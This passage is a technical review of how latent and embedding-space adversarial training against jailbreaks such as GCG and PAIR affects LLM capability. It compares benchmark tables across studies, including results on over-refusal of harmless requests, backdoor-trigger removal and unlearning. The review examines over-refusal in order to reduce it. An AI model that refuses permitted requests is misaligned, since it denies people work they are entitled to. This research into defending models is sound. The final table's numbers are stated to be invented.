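| With embedding and hidden-layer adversaries | 45.4 ± 0.1% | 5.86 ± 0.07 | 96.2 ± 1.6% | 2.5% | 0.7% |

Training with the adversaries lowered Llama-3-8B's scores by 2.6 points on MMLU, 0.07 on MT-Bench and 0.2 on compliance. Refusal training alone caused no measurable loss, so any loss comes from the adversaries. But with only three runs, a 95% confidence interval for the MMLU difference runs from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 1.3.

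Llama-2-7B's knowledge barely changed, but adding hidden-layer adversaries to the embedding adversary lowered its MT-Bench score by 0.36 points, about five standard errors. This is the clearest capability loss in the table, but it would have gone unnoticed in a comparison with refusal training alone because the scores from those runs varied so much.

Sheshadri and colleagues also added LAT to methods that remove hidden triggers or unwanted knowledge. This lowered MMLU by less than one point for trigger removal, 1.7 points for making Llama-2-7B forget Harry Potter, and 1.2 points for removing hazardous biology and hacking knowledge from Zephyr-7B with a method called RMU. When they added LAT to a cruder method, which trains the model to do badly on the unwanted text, MMLU rose from 48.0% to 56.6%. The cruder method alone had lowered Zephyr's score by almost 12 points, so LAT had a large loss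 to reduce.

ReFAT removes the refusal direction during training. As a matched control, Yu and colleagues used refusal training on the same data without the removal. They also tested embedding-space adversarial training and a LAT version of Llama-3-8B that Sheshadri and colleagues released.

| Model and training | MT-Bench | MMLU | XSTest | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 7.24 | 65.9% | 97.2% | 27.1% |
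| Refusal training | 6.85 | 65.0% | 96.4% | 28.3% |
| Embedding-space | 6.94 | 65.0% | 96.6% | 11.8% |
| ReFAT | 6.98 | 65.2% | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| Released LAT model | 6.54 | 63.8% | 98.0% | 9.1% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 7.02 | 58.9% | 92.4% | 63.5% |
| Refusal training | 6.70 | 58.2% | 88.4% | 57.5% |
| Embedding-space | 6.85 | 57.6% | 83.6% | 19.9% |
| ReFAT | 6.94 | 58.2% | 88.4% | 16.6% |
| Gemma-7B, original | 6.60 | 52.0% | 89.2% | 61.4% |
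| Refusal training | 6.46 | 52.4% | 88.4% | 54.7% |
| Embedding-space | 6.50 | 50.9% | 87.9% | 14.9% |
| ReFAT | 6.53 | 52.4% | 88.7% | 11.6% |

ReFAT scored at least as well as its control, refusal training without an adversary, on all three tests and all three models. Every ReFAT model lost MT-Bench points compared with the original, but the control lost more. Fine-tuning therefore caused the loss, which would be wrongly attributed to the adversary if ReFAT were compared only with the original model. The embedding-space runs did less well against refusal training, scoring 4.8 points lower on compliance for Mistral-7B and 1.5 points lower on MMLU for Gemma-7B. The table has no standard errors, so differences of a few tenths mean little.

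### One released model, conflicting scores

The released LAT model has no matched control in that table. Sheshadri and colleagues trained it on different data and with a different loss than Yu and colleagues used for refusal training, so the gap between the two models' scores can't be attributed to the adversary alone. The LAT model scored 0.70 points lower than the original Llama-3-8B on MT-Bench and 2.1 points lower on MMLU, but slightly higher on XSTest.

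Other measurements of LAT on Llama-3-8B give similar results for knowledge. MMLU fell by 2.5 points relative to the original model in Sheshadri and colleagues' runs, and by 1.9 points in a public LAT version tested by Akhondzadeh and colleagues. Refusal training alone did not lower Llama-3-8B's MMLU score in Sheshadri and colleagues' runs and lowered it by 0.9 points in Yu and colleagues' runs, so the adversaries probably account for at least half of the loss. However, both outside tests may well have used the same public model, which would make them repeated measurements of a single training run.

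Measured losses in answer quality differ between studies. On MT-Bench, Sheshadri and colleagues found a loss of 0.10 points from the original model, a seventh of what Yu and colleagues found. Sheshadri and colleagues used a single-turn version of the test, while the standard version includes a follow-up to each question, so the gap may arise because LAT does more damage in longer conversations. A different judge model or checkpoint could also explain it.

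The conflict is worse on XSTest. Akhondzadeh and colleagues recorded 52.8% compliance for the LAT model and 80.0% for the original, while Yu and colleagues recorded 98.0% and 97.2%. Yu and colleagues used only 100 of the prompts and averaged the verdicts of three existing judge models, all fine-tuned to assess whether an answer is safe. Refusals are also safe, so these judges may count some of them as compliance. The 17-point difference on the original model shows that the two groups' XSTest scores are not comparable, so a forecast of compliance has to specify both the test and the judge.

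### Answer quality after embedding-space training

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* reports much larger losses. Fu and Wang applied embedding-space adversarial training with a radius of 0.05 to six chat models. They measured AlpacaEval win rates against Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, with Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the judge. The win rates are adjusted for answer length, and 50% means that the two models' answers are equally good.

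| Model | Win rate before | Win rate after | Refusals that would explain the fall | GCG success before | GCG success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 76.9% | 36.7% | 52% | 84.6% | 12.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.0% | 15.8% | 83% | 74.6% | 7.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.7% | 67.5% | 22% | 41.0% | 23.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.0% | 45.7% | 47% | 11.2% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1% | 77.1% | 15% | 71.2% | 20.6% |
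| Gemma-2B | 64.0% | 41.8% | 35% | 41.8% | 18.0% |

The loss in win rate bears little relation to the protection gained. Qwen2.5-7B lost 14 points of win rate while the GCG attack's success rate fell by 51 points. Llama-3.1-8B (Llama-3-8B in the paper's text) lost 40 points while the attack's success rate fell by 8.

The fourth column shows what share of instructions a model would have to refuse for refusals alone to explain the fall in its win rate. It assumes that a refusal always loses the comparison and that the remaining answers are as good as before, so the share is one minus the ratio of the two win rates. For Mistral-7B, it is 83% of AlpacaEval's instructions. Xhonneux and colleagues trained an earlier version of Mistral-7B with a similar method, and it answered all 40 of their harmless requests. If the models of Fu and Wang behaved similarly, most of the fall came from worse answers.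 Counting the refusals among the AlpacaEval replies would settle this.

Fu and Wang's table has no non-adversarial control, so it doesn't show how much of the loss comes from the adversary and how much from the fine-tuning itself. Fine-tuning changes a model's style as well as its refusals. Fu and Wang take their benign data from UltraChat, where the answers were written by another model, and learning to imitate those answers could make a strong chat model worse. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* notes that most earlier work trains on answers written by other models.

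The settings also matter. In Yu and colleagues' tests, embedding-space training lowered Mistral-7B's MT-Bench score only from 7.02 to 6.85, which was still higher than the score after refusal training alone. They trained additions to all the linear layers, whereas Fu and Wang trained additions to the embedding layer and to the parts of attention that decide which tokens to look at. The model versions and tests also differ, but attacking the embeddings clearly doesn't have to cause a fall to 15.8%.

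Xhonneux and colleagues trained two models without the adversary, a comparison that Fu and Wang's table lacks. They did this only for their CAPO variant, which uses no benign data. They measured the changes in MMLU and in ARC, a set of school science questions with an easy and a challenge part, but not in answer quality. The last column below subtracts these changes from those in their main results.

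| Model and test | Change without adversary | Change with adversary | Effect of adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, MMLU | −0.1 | −1.4 | −1.3 |
| Gemma-2B, ARC easy | +9.4 | −2.6 | −12.0 |
| Gemma-2B, ARC challenge | +10.7 | −4.4 | −15.1 |
| Phi-3-mini, MMLU | −4.1 | −2.2 | +1.9 |
| Phi-3-mini, ARC easy | −2.1 | +0.5 | +2.6 |
| Phi-3-mini, ARC challenge | −5.9 | −5.3 | +0.6 |

Adversarial training seems to have slightly reduced the capability of both Gemma-2B and Phi-3-mini relative to the original models. However, compared with controls trained without the adversary, the adversary had opposite effects on the two models. On Gemma-2B, training without the adversary improved ARC scores substantially, and adding the adversary removed the gain. On Phi-3-mini, the fine-tuning accounts for the whole loss, and the adversary slightly reduced that loss. Attributing these differences to the adversary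 assumes that the other training settings matched, and the results are reported without standard errors. Training without the adversary did not make either model noticeably more robust to GCG.

### Harmless requests that sound harmful

*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested several defences on 130 harmless OR-Bench requests, using a judge model that counted both direct and indirect refusals. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B, including scores on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that the model answers in its own words.

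| Training | Over-refusal on OR-Bench | MMLU | TriviaQA | PAIR success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 10.0% | 62.6% | 52.4 | 62.4% |
| Refusal training | 18.6% | 62.9% | 59.9 | 40.3% |
| Untargeted LAT | 37.2% | 63.0% | 51.1 | 39.0% |
| Targeted LAT | 44.6% | 62.2% | 51.6 | 11.3% |
| ReFAT | 29.2% | 62.4% | 52.7 | 23.9% |

Over-refusal was more than twice as high after targeted LAT as after refusal training, while the MMLU score fell by less than a point. With 130 requests, the standard error of the difference between two over-refusal rates is about five or six points. The increases after both kinds of LAT are therefore too large to be sampling noise, but the increase after ReFAT is only about twice its standard error.

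The TriviaQA scores are harder to interpret. Both kinds of LAT scored about one point below the original model and ReFAT scored slightly above it, but all three were seven to nine points below refusal training. Yi and colleagues present refusal training as a competing defence, not as a control with matched data, so a difference in benign data could explain this gap and part of the difference in over-refusal.

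On three other models, ReFAT had almost no effect on over-refusal beyond that of refusal training.

| Model | Original | Refusal training | ReFAT | PAIR success, refusal training | PAIR success, ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.5% | 49.2% | 45.7% | 62.9% | 72.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 13.1% | 23.1% | 23.8% | 59.7% | 56.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.5% | 30.2% | 31.0% | 78.6% | 81.1% |

ReFAT also gave these models little or no extra protection against PAIR. It did protect Llama-3-8B, the one model whose over-refusal increased. Yu and colleagues, however, found that ReFAT halved PAIR's success rate on Mistral-7B, from 43.4% to 21.8%, so Yi and colleagues may not have used good settings.

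Yi and colleagues also looked at where the falsely refused requests lie in the model's activations. Before adversarial training, harmless requests that sound harmful clustered with other harmless requests, but afterwards they lay between harmless and harmful ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) likewise finds that over-refused requests lie in the boundary region.

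Comparing finished models from different developers would not have revealed this cost. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audited 21 models and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests (r = −0.032). Over-refusal ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, and several models almost never complied with harmful requests. But these models differ in data, size and training, which can hide a trade-off that appears when a trainer changes only the adversary.

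### The limits of MMLU

Most papers on these methods report MMLU and often cite a small change in it as evidence that training preserved general capability. The results above give several reasons not to rely on MMLU for this.

MMLU scores can stay level while a model becomes much less useful. Before a separate correction for over-refusal, Yi and colleagues' variant of ReFAT raised Llama-3-8B's MMLU score from 62.6% to 63.2%, but it also raised over-refusal on OR-Bench from 10.0% to 52.3%. In tests by Xhonneux and colleagues, R2D2 refused more than half of the harmless requests. Its MMLU score was still 61.7%, above the 60.3% of Zephyr-7B, an ordinary chat model built from the same base.

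Switching on the chat formatting helps only a little. With it on, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions (5.4%) and a Zephyr model with embedding-space training refused 217 (3.8%), while the ordinary chat models refused none. Exam questions seldom sound like harmful requests, so a model can answer nearly all of them and still refuse a large share of borderline requests.

Small models' MMLU scores also have little room to fall. Gemma-2B scored 38.9%, only 13.9 points above guessing. Embedding-space training lowered that score by just 0.6 points, but it reduced MT-Bench from 5.76 to 4.64, almost a fifth. A model that has become terse or repetitive can still choose correctly among MMLU's four answers.

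A clear fall in MMLU is still informative. The loss of about two points after LAT on Llama-3-8B suggests some damage outside refusal, because the adversary never attacked exam questions. An unchanged score gives no evidence about over-refusal and very little about answer quality.

### Larger models, reasoning and agents

The chat models in these comparisons all have fewer than ten billion parameters, and none of the tests involves long reasoning or tool use. Sheshadri and colleagues list model size as a limitation. They also warn that LAT is difficult to configure and that the choice of dataset, layers and radius strongly affects the outcome. A measured loss therefore applies to one particular configuration, and extending it to a much larger model is a guess.

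The nearest evidence on reasoning comes from *AdvChain* (2025), which uses a different kind of adversarial training that does not alter activations. It fine-tunes reasoning models on specially constructed chains of thought, some of which begin with needless hesitation and then correct it. On two small reasoning models, competition mathematics scores fell from 51.3% to 49.3% and from 71.4% to 69.5%, while coding scores fell from 37.6% to 36.5% and from 53.0% to 52.4%. These are comparisons with the original models, so fine-tuning itself may again be the cause.

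*Constitutional adapters* (2026) alters activations while the model is in use rather than during training. Its interventions caused little or no loss on MMLU or on a school mathematics test with reasoning switched on, but the lightweight versions lowered pass rates on a coding test and a tool-calling test, by amounts that varied between seeds. If LAT has a similar effect, knowledge tests would not detect it. For a LAT model that will be used as an agent, it is therefore worth adding coding and tool-calling tests to both the adversarial run and its control.

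### Where the loss falls

The one-sided calculation predicted that attacking only harmful requests would move the refusal threshold towards the harmless side, increasing refusals most among borderline requests. The Llama-3-8B results fit that prediction. If the positions of OR-Bench requests along the refusal direction follow a Gaussian, the threshold must move by about 0.75 standard deviations for the over-refusal rate to rise from 18.6% to 44.6%. The equivalent shifts are 0.57 standard deviations for untargeted LAT and 0.35 for ReFAT.

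If ordinary harmless requests have the same spread, shifting the threshold by three quarters of a standard deviation would raise their refusal rate from 0.1% to only about 1%. One threshold shift can therefore explain both the heavy over-refusal on OR-Bench and the nearly perfect compliance that Sheshadri and colleagues measured on less difficult requests. However, this fits a model to known results, which is much easier than forecasting them. A proper test would calculate the shift from activations before training, then compare it with the result.

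Yu and colleagues' results are the main evidence against the prediction. ReFAT made all three of their models more robust without lowering XSTest compliance below that of refusal training. However, their training data included 150 other XSTest prompts, which are the same kind of request as the test prompts. The choice of judges also makes the scores uncertain.

Image research also suggested that the discarded features would matter little outside the task in which the network learned them. In the refusal-training runs with a matched control, MMLU scores fell by 0 to 2.6 points, which broadly supports this. The largest losses in any of these measurements are in AlpacaEval win rates, which measure answer quality, and image theory has no formula for predicting them. These losses will remain unexplained until someone repeats the runs with a control, so a forecast should give answer quality a wide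 range.

A typical accuracy loss from image classifiers would have been a poor prediction for LAT. Robust networks lose 7.9 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is about three times the MMLU loss of Llama-3-8B after LAT but less than a third of the increase in over-refusal in Yi and colleagues' test of targeted LAT.

### How the loss grows with the radius

Published measurements do not yet test the predicted curve. Fu and Wang used only one radius, and Sheshadri and colleagues tabulate results only for the radius they selected.

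Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with CAPO at several radii. MMLU scores ranged from about 39% for models with little robustness to 0% for highly robust ones. A score of 0% is far below guessing, so the worst models must have stopped giving valid answers. The paper's main text links the low scores to large radii, but an appendix links them to small ones.

Neither version agrees with the paper's other results. The Gemma-2B model in the main comparison used a radius of 0.1, the largest in the plot, and scored 37.5%. Gemma-2B trained with no adversary lost only 0.1 points. Unless other settings differed, the score should not have collapsed at either end of the plot. The radius for ordinary embedding-space training of Gemma-2B and Phi-3-mini is also uncertain, because the text gives 0.1 and the table of settings gives 0.3.

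A second sweep changed β, which sets how strongly CAPO pushes a model towards refusal. For this sweep, the paper's text and appendix agree with each other and with the theory. The strongest push reduced MMLU to about 25%, no better than guessing, while the weakest left it at 38% but gave much less robustness. Yi and colleagues report that output from their variant of ReFAT became less fluent when they removed too much of the refusal direction. Both results support the general idea that capability loss grows with stronger adversarial training, but they don't show whether it rises steadily, levels off as in the two-sided Gaussian calculation, or appears suddenly at some radius.

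### Whether more data remove the loss

None of these experiments varies the amount of data in matched pairs of runs, so they cannot distinguish a temporary loss from a permanent one. They show that adding a small number of borderline examples is not always enough to prevent over-refusal. Yi and colleagues added 128 OR-Bench requests to 10,000 other training examples for this purpose. Before they applied a separate correction, the trained Llama-3-8B model still refused 52.3% of the test requests, Gemma-7B refused 48.5% and Mistral-7B refused 83.1%.

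A permanent loss could explain these figures, but so could too few borderline examples or too little weight on them. Only about one in eighty training examples was a borderline request. Repeating the runs with several times as many borderline requests, with and without the adversary, would test the prediction directly.

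## Choose training settings that limit the loss

Besides adding borderline requests, the trainer can limit the loss by adjusting the radius, the layers and token positions that the adversary may alter, the weight of the adversarial loss, and the form of the benign loss. Few published experiments change one of these settings at a time, so some choices have to be based on theory.

### Radius

A radius copied from another project can be far too large or too small. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), for instance, ran LAT with an L2 limit of 6.0 at the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24. Activation norms usually grow with depth. If the norm were 10 at layer 8 and 40 at layer 24, this limit would allow a change of 60% at layer 8 but 15% at layer 24. Setting each layer's limit as a fraction of that layer's average activation norm avoids the imbalance. The radius should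 also stay well below the length of the refusal direction at that layer.

Sheshadri and colleagues needed different radii at different depths when they removed hazardous knowledge with RMU, which trains a model to scramble its activations at one chosen layer. An attack two layers below that layer needed a smaller radius, because a larger one prevented the model from unlearning anything.

The main experiments in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* use a single radius, but an appendix compares seven, from 0 to 0.1. Vicuna-7B's win rate fell rapidly as the radius grew, and Qwen2.5-7B was also very sensitive to the radius. The adversary therefore caused at least part of Vicuna's loss in answer quality.

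The shape of the limit matters as well as its size. In theory, measuring alterations in units of the data's spread should reduce the clean loss. Sheshadri and colleagues tried this while making Llama-2-7B forget Harry Potter. They used a familiarity score to measure how much Harry Potter detail the model revealed after reading a summary of the books. With an ordinary limit, adding the adversary lowered MMLU by 1.7 points and familiarity from 0.116 to 0.039. With the rescaled limit, adding it raised MMLU by 0.8 points but lowered familiarity only from 0.130 to 0.119. The limit may not explain all of this difference, because the second experiment also trained low-rank adapters (small additions to the weights).

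*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes an adversary with no radius ε. The adversary trains the early layers to produce harmful output, while a second loss term keeps them working on benign text. This removes the need to choose a norm, but formulas that depend on ε don't apply.

### Layers and positions

Attacking very early or very late layers during training has drawbacks. Yi and colleagues found that harmful and harmless requests are largely mixed together in shallow layers and separate in deeper ones, so an adversary at a shallow layer can make one look like the other with a smaller change. An attack near the end of the model leaves few later layers to correct it.

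He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, tested the second point on language models used as text classifiers. They froze the model and trained only a small correction to its activations at one layer. A correction at a late layer gave much weaker protection against GCG than one at an early or middle layer, and clean accuracy was high in all three cases. They changed the layer of the correction and not the attack, so this is indirect evidence about where the adversary should act.

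Their main results also compare LAT with embedding-space training on film-review classification.

| Model | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, LAT | Clean accuracy, embedding-space | GCG success, LAT | GCG success, embedding-space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 95% | 98% | 2% | 8% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 100% | 95% | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 97% | 96% | 98% | 14% | 19% |

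LAT protected all three models more than embedding-space training did, but it also reduced their clean accuracy more. However, the LAT runs trained every weight and the embedding-space runs trained less than 1% of them, which could explain part of both differences.

Attacking more layers at the same radius makes the adversary stronger, because changes at successive layers can add up. A trainer who moves from one layer to four should start with about a quarter of the radius at each. On Llama-2-7B, adding four hidden-layer adversaries to an embedding adversary lowered GCG's success rate by only 1.2 points and reduced the model's MT-Bench score by about a third of a point. For a model that already resists attacks well, the embedding adversary alone may be the better choice.

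The most effective place to alter a layer is the residual stream. When Yi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the stream after a complete layer, 38.6% of harmful requests in one test set succeeded, compared with 6.8% when they removed it only from the attention output.

The adversary should be able to alter many prompt positions. He et al. prove that correcting only the last token is not enough in general, because attention can still carry altered information from earlier tokens. In their experiments, correcting twenty tokens instead of one reduced GCG's success rate from 61% to 26% with no change in clean accuracy. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* also favours attacking the prompt. But if the disturbance is limited separately for each token, the total grows with prompt length, so the pilot runs should use prompts of realistic length.

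### Adversarial weight and cut-off

The threshold example showed that giving harmful requests more weight increases over-refusal. Their effective weight depends on the loss function as well as the weight set in the code, because some loss functions keep training the model toward refusal long after it has learned to refuse.

Let p be the probability of the harmful answer. The embedding-space method of Xhonneux and colleagues minimises ln p, which has no lower limit. Reducing p from 1% to 0.1% lowers the loss as much as reducing it from 10% to 1%. Sheshadri and colleagues minimise −ln(1−p) instead. The strength of the push on ln p is then

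$$\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is 1 at p = 50% and only about 0.01 at p = 1%. This loss mostly switches itself off once the harmful answer is unlikely.

The first kind of loss needs a cut-off, beyond which the code reduces the gradient to a thousandth of its size. Xhonneux and colleagues stopped pushing down the harmful answer at ln p = −5, a probability of 0.7%, and stopped pushing up the refusal at a loss of 0.5, a probability of 61%. Fu and Wang relaxed these values to −3 and 1.0, or 5% and 37%. Four of six models had higher win rates with the relaxed values, including Vicuna-7B (36.7% against 23.6%) and Qwen2.5-7B (77.1% against 71.1%). Llama-2-7B hardly changed, and Llama-3.1-8B did worse (45.7% against 52.5%). The comparison covers only win rates, so the relaxed values may also have reduced protection.

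A trainer can also weaken the adversary by giving it no target. In a test by Sheshadri and colleagues, untargeted LAT harmed general performance less than targeted LAT, but it protected much less well against GCG and attacks that write the beginning of the model's answer.

### Benign data

A KL penalty is a sensible default for a strong chat model. Sheshadri and colleagues preferred it to ordinary training on benign answers, although they give no table comparing the two. They suggest that it helps most when the benign answers are worse than those the model could write itself, because the penalty doesn't train the model to imitate them.

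The KL penalty also preserves the original model's wrong refusals. To correct them, the trainer needs good written answers to the refused requests and an ordinary training loss on those answers, and can keep the KL penalty for everything else.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that refusal training also teaches a model to react to the harmless cues in harmful requests. R2D2's refusals of blunt commands fit this account.

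Borderline requests should therefore resemble the harmful training requests in features that are not themselves harmful, such as wording and format. One way to write them is to give each harmful request a harmless purpose while changing as little else as possible. Rewrites left out of training can be used to test whether the model has learned to tell the two kinds of request apart.

### Evening out the embedding matrix

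Fu and Wang designed a regulariser, an extra penalty in the training loss, to improve the balance between robustness and usefulness. Their robustness bound improves when the largest singular values of the embedding matrix are smaller and the smallest ones are larger. The method, ER-CAT, minimises

$$\alpha L_{\text{harmful}} + L_{\text{benign}} + \gamma\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2,$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values, $\bar\sigma$ is their average, α is the adversarial weight and γ sets the strength of the regulariser.

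Their simplified transformer suggests why this could also help on unaltered prompts. If it has two features of variance 1, the embedding stretches them by factors of 2 and 0.5, and the radius is 0.5, then the model shrinks the first feature to 89% of its proper contribution and the second to 33%. The resulting clean error is 23% of the label variance. If both factors were 1.25, the model would keep 76% of each feature and the error would be 6%. The formula greatly exaggerates losses in large models, so only the direction of this effect is useful.

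The results on chat models are mixed.

| Model | Win rate, plain training | Win rate, ER-CAT | GCG success, plain training | GCG success, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 36.7% | 65.1% | 12.6% | 16.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.8% | 29.1% | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 67.5% | 65.8% | 23.6% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.7% | 29.7% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.1% | 74.1% | 20.6% | 16.8% |
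| Gemma-2B | 41.8% | 40.4% | 18.0% | 16.0% |

No model improved on both scores. Vicuna's win rate rose 28 points, while its protection against GCG fell slightly and the success rate of PAIR, another attack, rose from 7.8% to 16.0%. Llama-3.1's win rate fell 16 points, and its protection rose by one point.

The comparison also changes the adversarial weight, which was 0.1 for ER-CAT and 0.5 for plain training. A lower weight could raise win rates without any regulariser. When Fu and Wang varied γ on Vicuna, the win rate was already 59.0% at the weakest setting and showed no steady trend at stronger ones, which fits this explanation. But a lower weight alone would not explain the better protection on four of the models, so the regulariser may have helped there. A run with a weight of 0.1 and no regulariser (γ = 0) would separate the two effects. Until someone reports one, lowering the adversarial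 weight is the simpler change to try first.

### Giving hard examples more weight

Most methods average the adversarial loss over the harmful requests in a batch. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, propose WARDEN, which gives more weight to requests on which the attack works well. It looks for the weighting with the highest loss among all those within a KL divergence r of equal weights. This is equivalent to minimising

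$$\lambda r+(\lambda+\kappa)\ln\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\Big)$$

over λ ≥ 0, where $L_i$ is the loss on request i and κ is a small constant for stability. Each request then has a weight proportional to $e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}$. Suppose three requests have a loss of 1 and a fourth has a loss of 3. The fourth receives 29% of the weight if λ + κ is 10, and 71% if it is 1.

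One version of WARDEN recalculates λ at every step, and another learns it along with the model. The table shows some results of adding WARDEN to ordinary embedding-space training and to CAPO, the variant without benign data. Attack success is averaged over four kinds of attack.

| Model and base method | Version of λ | Attack success | Harmless requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | Recalculated | 22.6% → 12.1% | 97.5% → 47.5% | 58.2% → 56.5% |
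| Mistral-7B, CAPO | Recalculated | 44.1% → 20.6% | 97.5% → 95% | 51.5% → 52.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, CAPO | Recalculated | 0% → 0.1% | 85% → 97.5% | 45.8% → 45.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, embedding-space | Learned | 6.3% → 0% | 100% → 65% | 64.2% → 63.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, embedding-space | Recalculated | 6.3% → 4.5% | 100% → 100% | 64.2% → 64.0% |

WARDEN made Mistral much more robust with little loss of capability, but Zephyr began to refuse half of the harmless requests, a change that would hardly have shown up in its MMLU score. There were only 40 of these requests, so each one counts for 2.5 points, but sampling noise can't explain a 50-point fall in compliance.

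WARDEN risks causing over-refusal. The harmful requests with the highest loss are likely to include those that most resemble harmless ones, and giving them extra weight moves the refusal threshold towards harmless requests. Stronger reweighting also didn't always improve robustness. On Mistral, the attack success rate was lowest at r ≈ 0.1 and rose at larger values. A trainer who uses WARDEN should add borderline requests and check over-refusal at each value of r.

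### Corrections after training

Yi and colleagues correct over-refusal while the model is in use. At each layer, they train a linear classifier with weights v and bias b to distinguish borderline harmless requests from ordinary ones. If the classifier gives activations h a probability above a small limit p₀ of being borderline, the method moves them just far enough to bring the probability down to p₀:

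$$h' = h-\frac{v^{\top}h+b-\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}}{\|v\|^2}\,v.$$

This calibration step reduced over-refusal from 52.3% to 36.2% on Llama-3-8B, from 83.1% to 45.0% on Mistral-7B and from 48.5% to 33.1% on Gemma-7B. All three models still refused far more than they had before adversarial training.

The paper's main results give a different figure for the complete method on Llama-3-8B, 26.2%, compared with 29.2% for ReFAT. The two methods also differ in how they train the model, so this 3-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of the calibration step, and with 130 test requests it is well within sampling error.

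Calibration can weaken protection, because the classifier is not trained on harmful requests and may classify some of them as borderline. On Mistral, the success rate of the strongest attack rose from 10.7% to 26.4% with calibration. On Llama-3 it fell from 67.9% to 13.8%, which is harder to explain.

*Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) changes how the model picks its next word without modifying its activations. When a model wrongly refuses, words that would begin an answer are often still among its likely choices, and the method can raise their probability. Across five datasets, it reduced refusals of borderline requests by 10.35% on average and slightly increased refusals of malicious ones.

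Another option is to average the trained model's weights with the original's, as in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025). That method trains with random perturbations in selected layers, which are weaker than LAT's worst-case perturbations, but the averaging step works after any fine-tuning. Varying the proportions of the two models gives a range of mixtures to test from one training run.

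### Remedies from image training

Image researchers often use a loss called TRADES, which dates from 2019, to balance clean and robust accuracy:

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x+\delta)\big).$$

The first term rewards the right label on the unaltered picture. The second penalises any change in the prediction under attack, and β sets the balance between the two. The nearest equivalent for activations is the penalty that Chen and colleagues apply to altered harmless requests. Adding such a penalty to one-sided LAT could help keep the threshold from shifting, because it would make the attack closer to two-sided.

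More synthetic data and larger models also help image classifiers. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated pictures and fitted the formula

$$\text{loss}=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E,$$

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of pictures, and A, B, a, b and E are constants. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, and it depends on the quality of the pictures. Their best network, trained on 300 million pictures, reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The formula predicts a ceiling near 90%, which is also about how well people do, since roughly a tenth of the altered pictures no longer match their labels.

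The loss in this formula is a TRADES loss, which combines clean and robust performance, so the formula can't predict clean accuracy separately. In the benign data, having more answers may not make up for their poor quality.

Synthetic data are already common in LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues used language models to write their harmful requests, harmful answers and refusals, but they don't report how the capability loss changes with the amount of synthetic data. There is little evidence on how model size affects the loss. In He and colleagues' film-review results, LAT lowered clean accuracy by 1 point at 1.4 billion parameters, 5 points at 3 billion and 3 points at 8 billion. The three models come from different families, so these results don't establish whether larger models lose less accuracy.

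### A worked decision

A small set of pilot runs can show which setting to change. Each likely cause of loss leaves a different pattern.

| Cause | Pattern | Setting to change |
|---|---|---|
| Spill-over from fine-tuning | The loss is already there at radius 0 | Use a KL penalty or better benign answers, or train for fewer steps |
| Too little data | Refusals rise on new borderline requests but hardly at all on those in the training set | Add more varied borderline requests |
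| Misplaced threshold | Refusals rise on both sets, and a small shift towards answering fixes them with little loss of protection | Give borderline requests more weight, lower the adversarial weight or relax the cut-off |
| Unavoidable conflict | Refusals rise on both sets, and any shift that fixes them gives up the protection | Reduce the radius, attack a layer with better separation or give the model more context |

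To test for a misplaced threshold, the trainer can record the log-odds that the model begins with a refusal. The trainer then subtracts the same constant for every request, choosing one that returns over-refusal to its level in the control run. If the model still refuses attacked harmful requests, the log-odds still separate them from harmless ones and only the threshold is wrong.

Suppose a trainer plans to attack one middle layer where the refusal direction has a length of 8. Radii of 0, 1, 2 and 4 cover the range up to half that length. If both classes have equal weight, the threshold example predicts over-refusal of 2.3%, 4.0%, 6.7% and 15.9% at these radii, so over-refusal should rise faster as the radius grows. Three random seeds per radius make twelve runs. The LAT runs of Sheshadri and colleagues each took less than 12 hours on one GPU, so twelve similar runs would take at most 144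 GPU-hours. With 500 borderline test requests, the standard error of a 20% refusal rate is about 1.8 percentage points.

The averages might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Run | Refusals, training borderline requests | Refusals, new borderline requests | Win rate on answered requests | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8% | 8% | 50% | 45% |
| Radius 0 | 9% | 10% | 45% | 40% |
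| Radius 1 | 10% | 14% | 45% | 20% |
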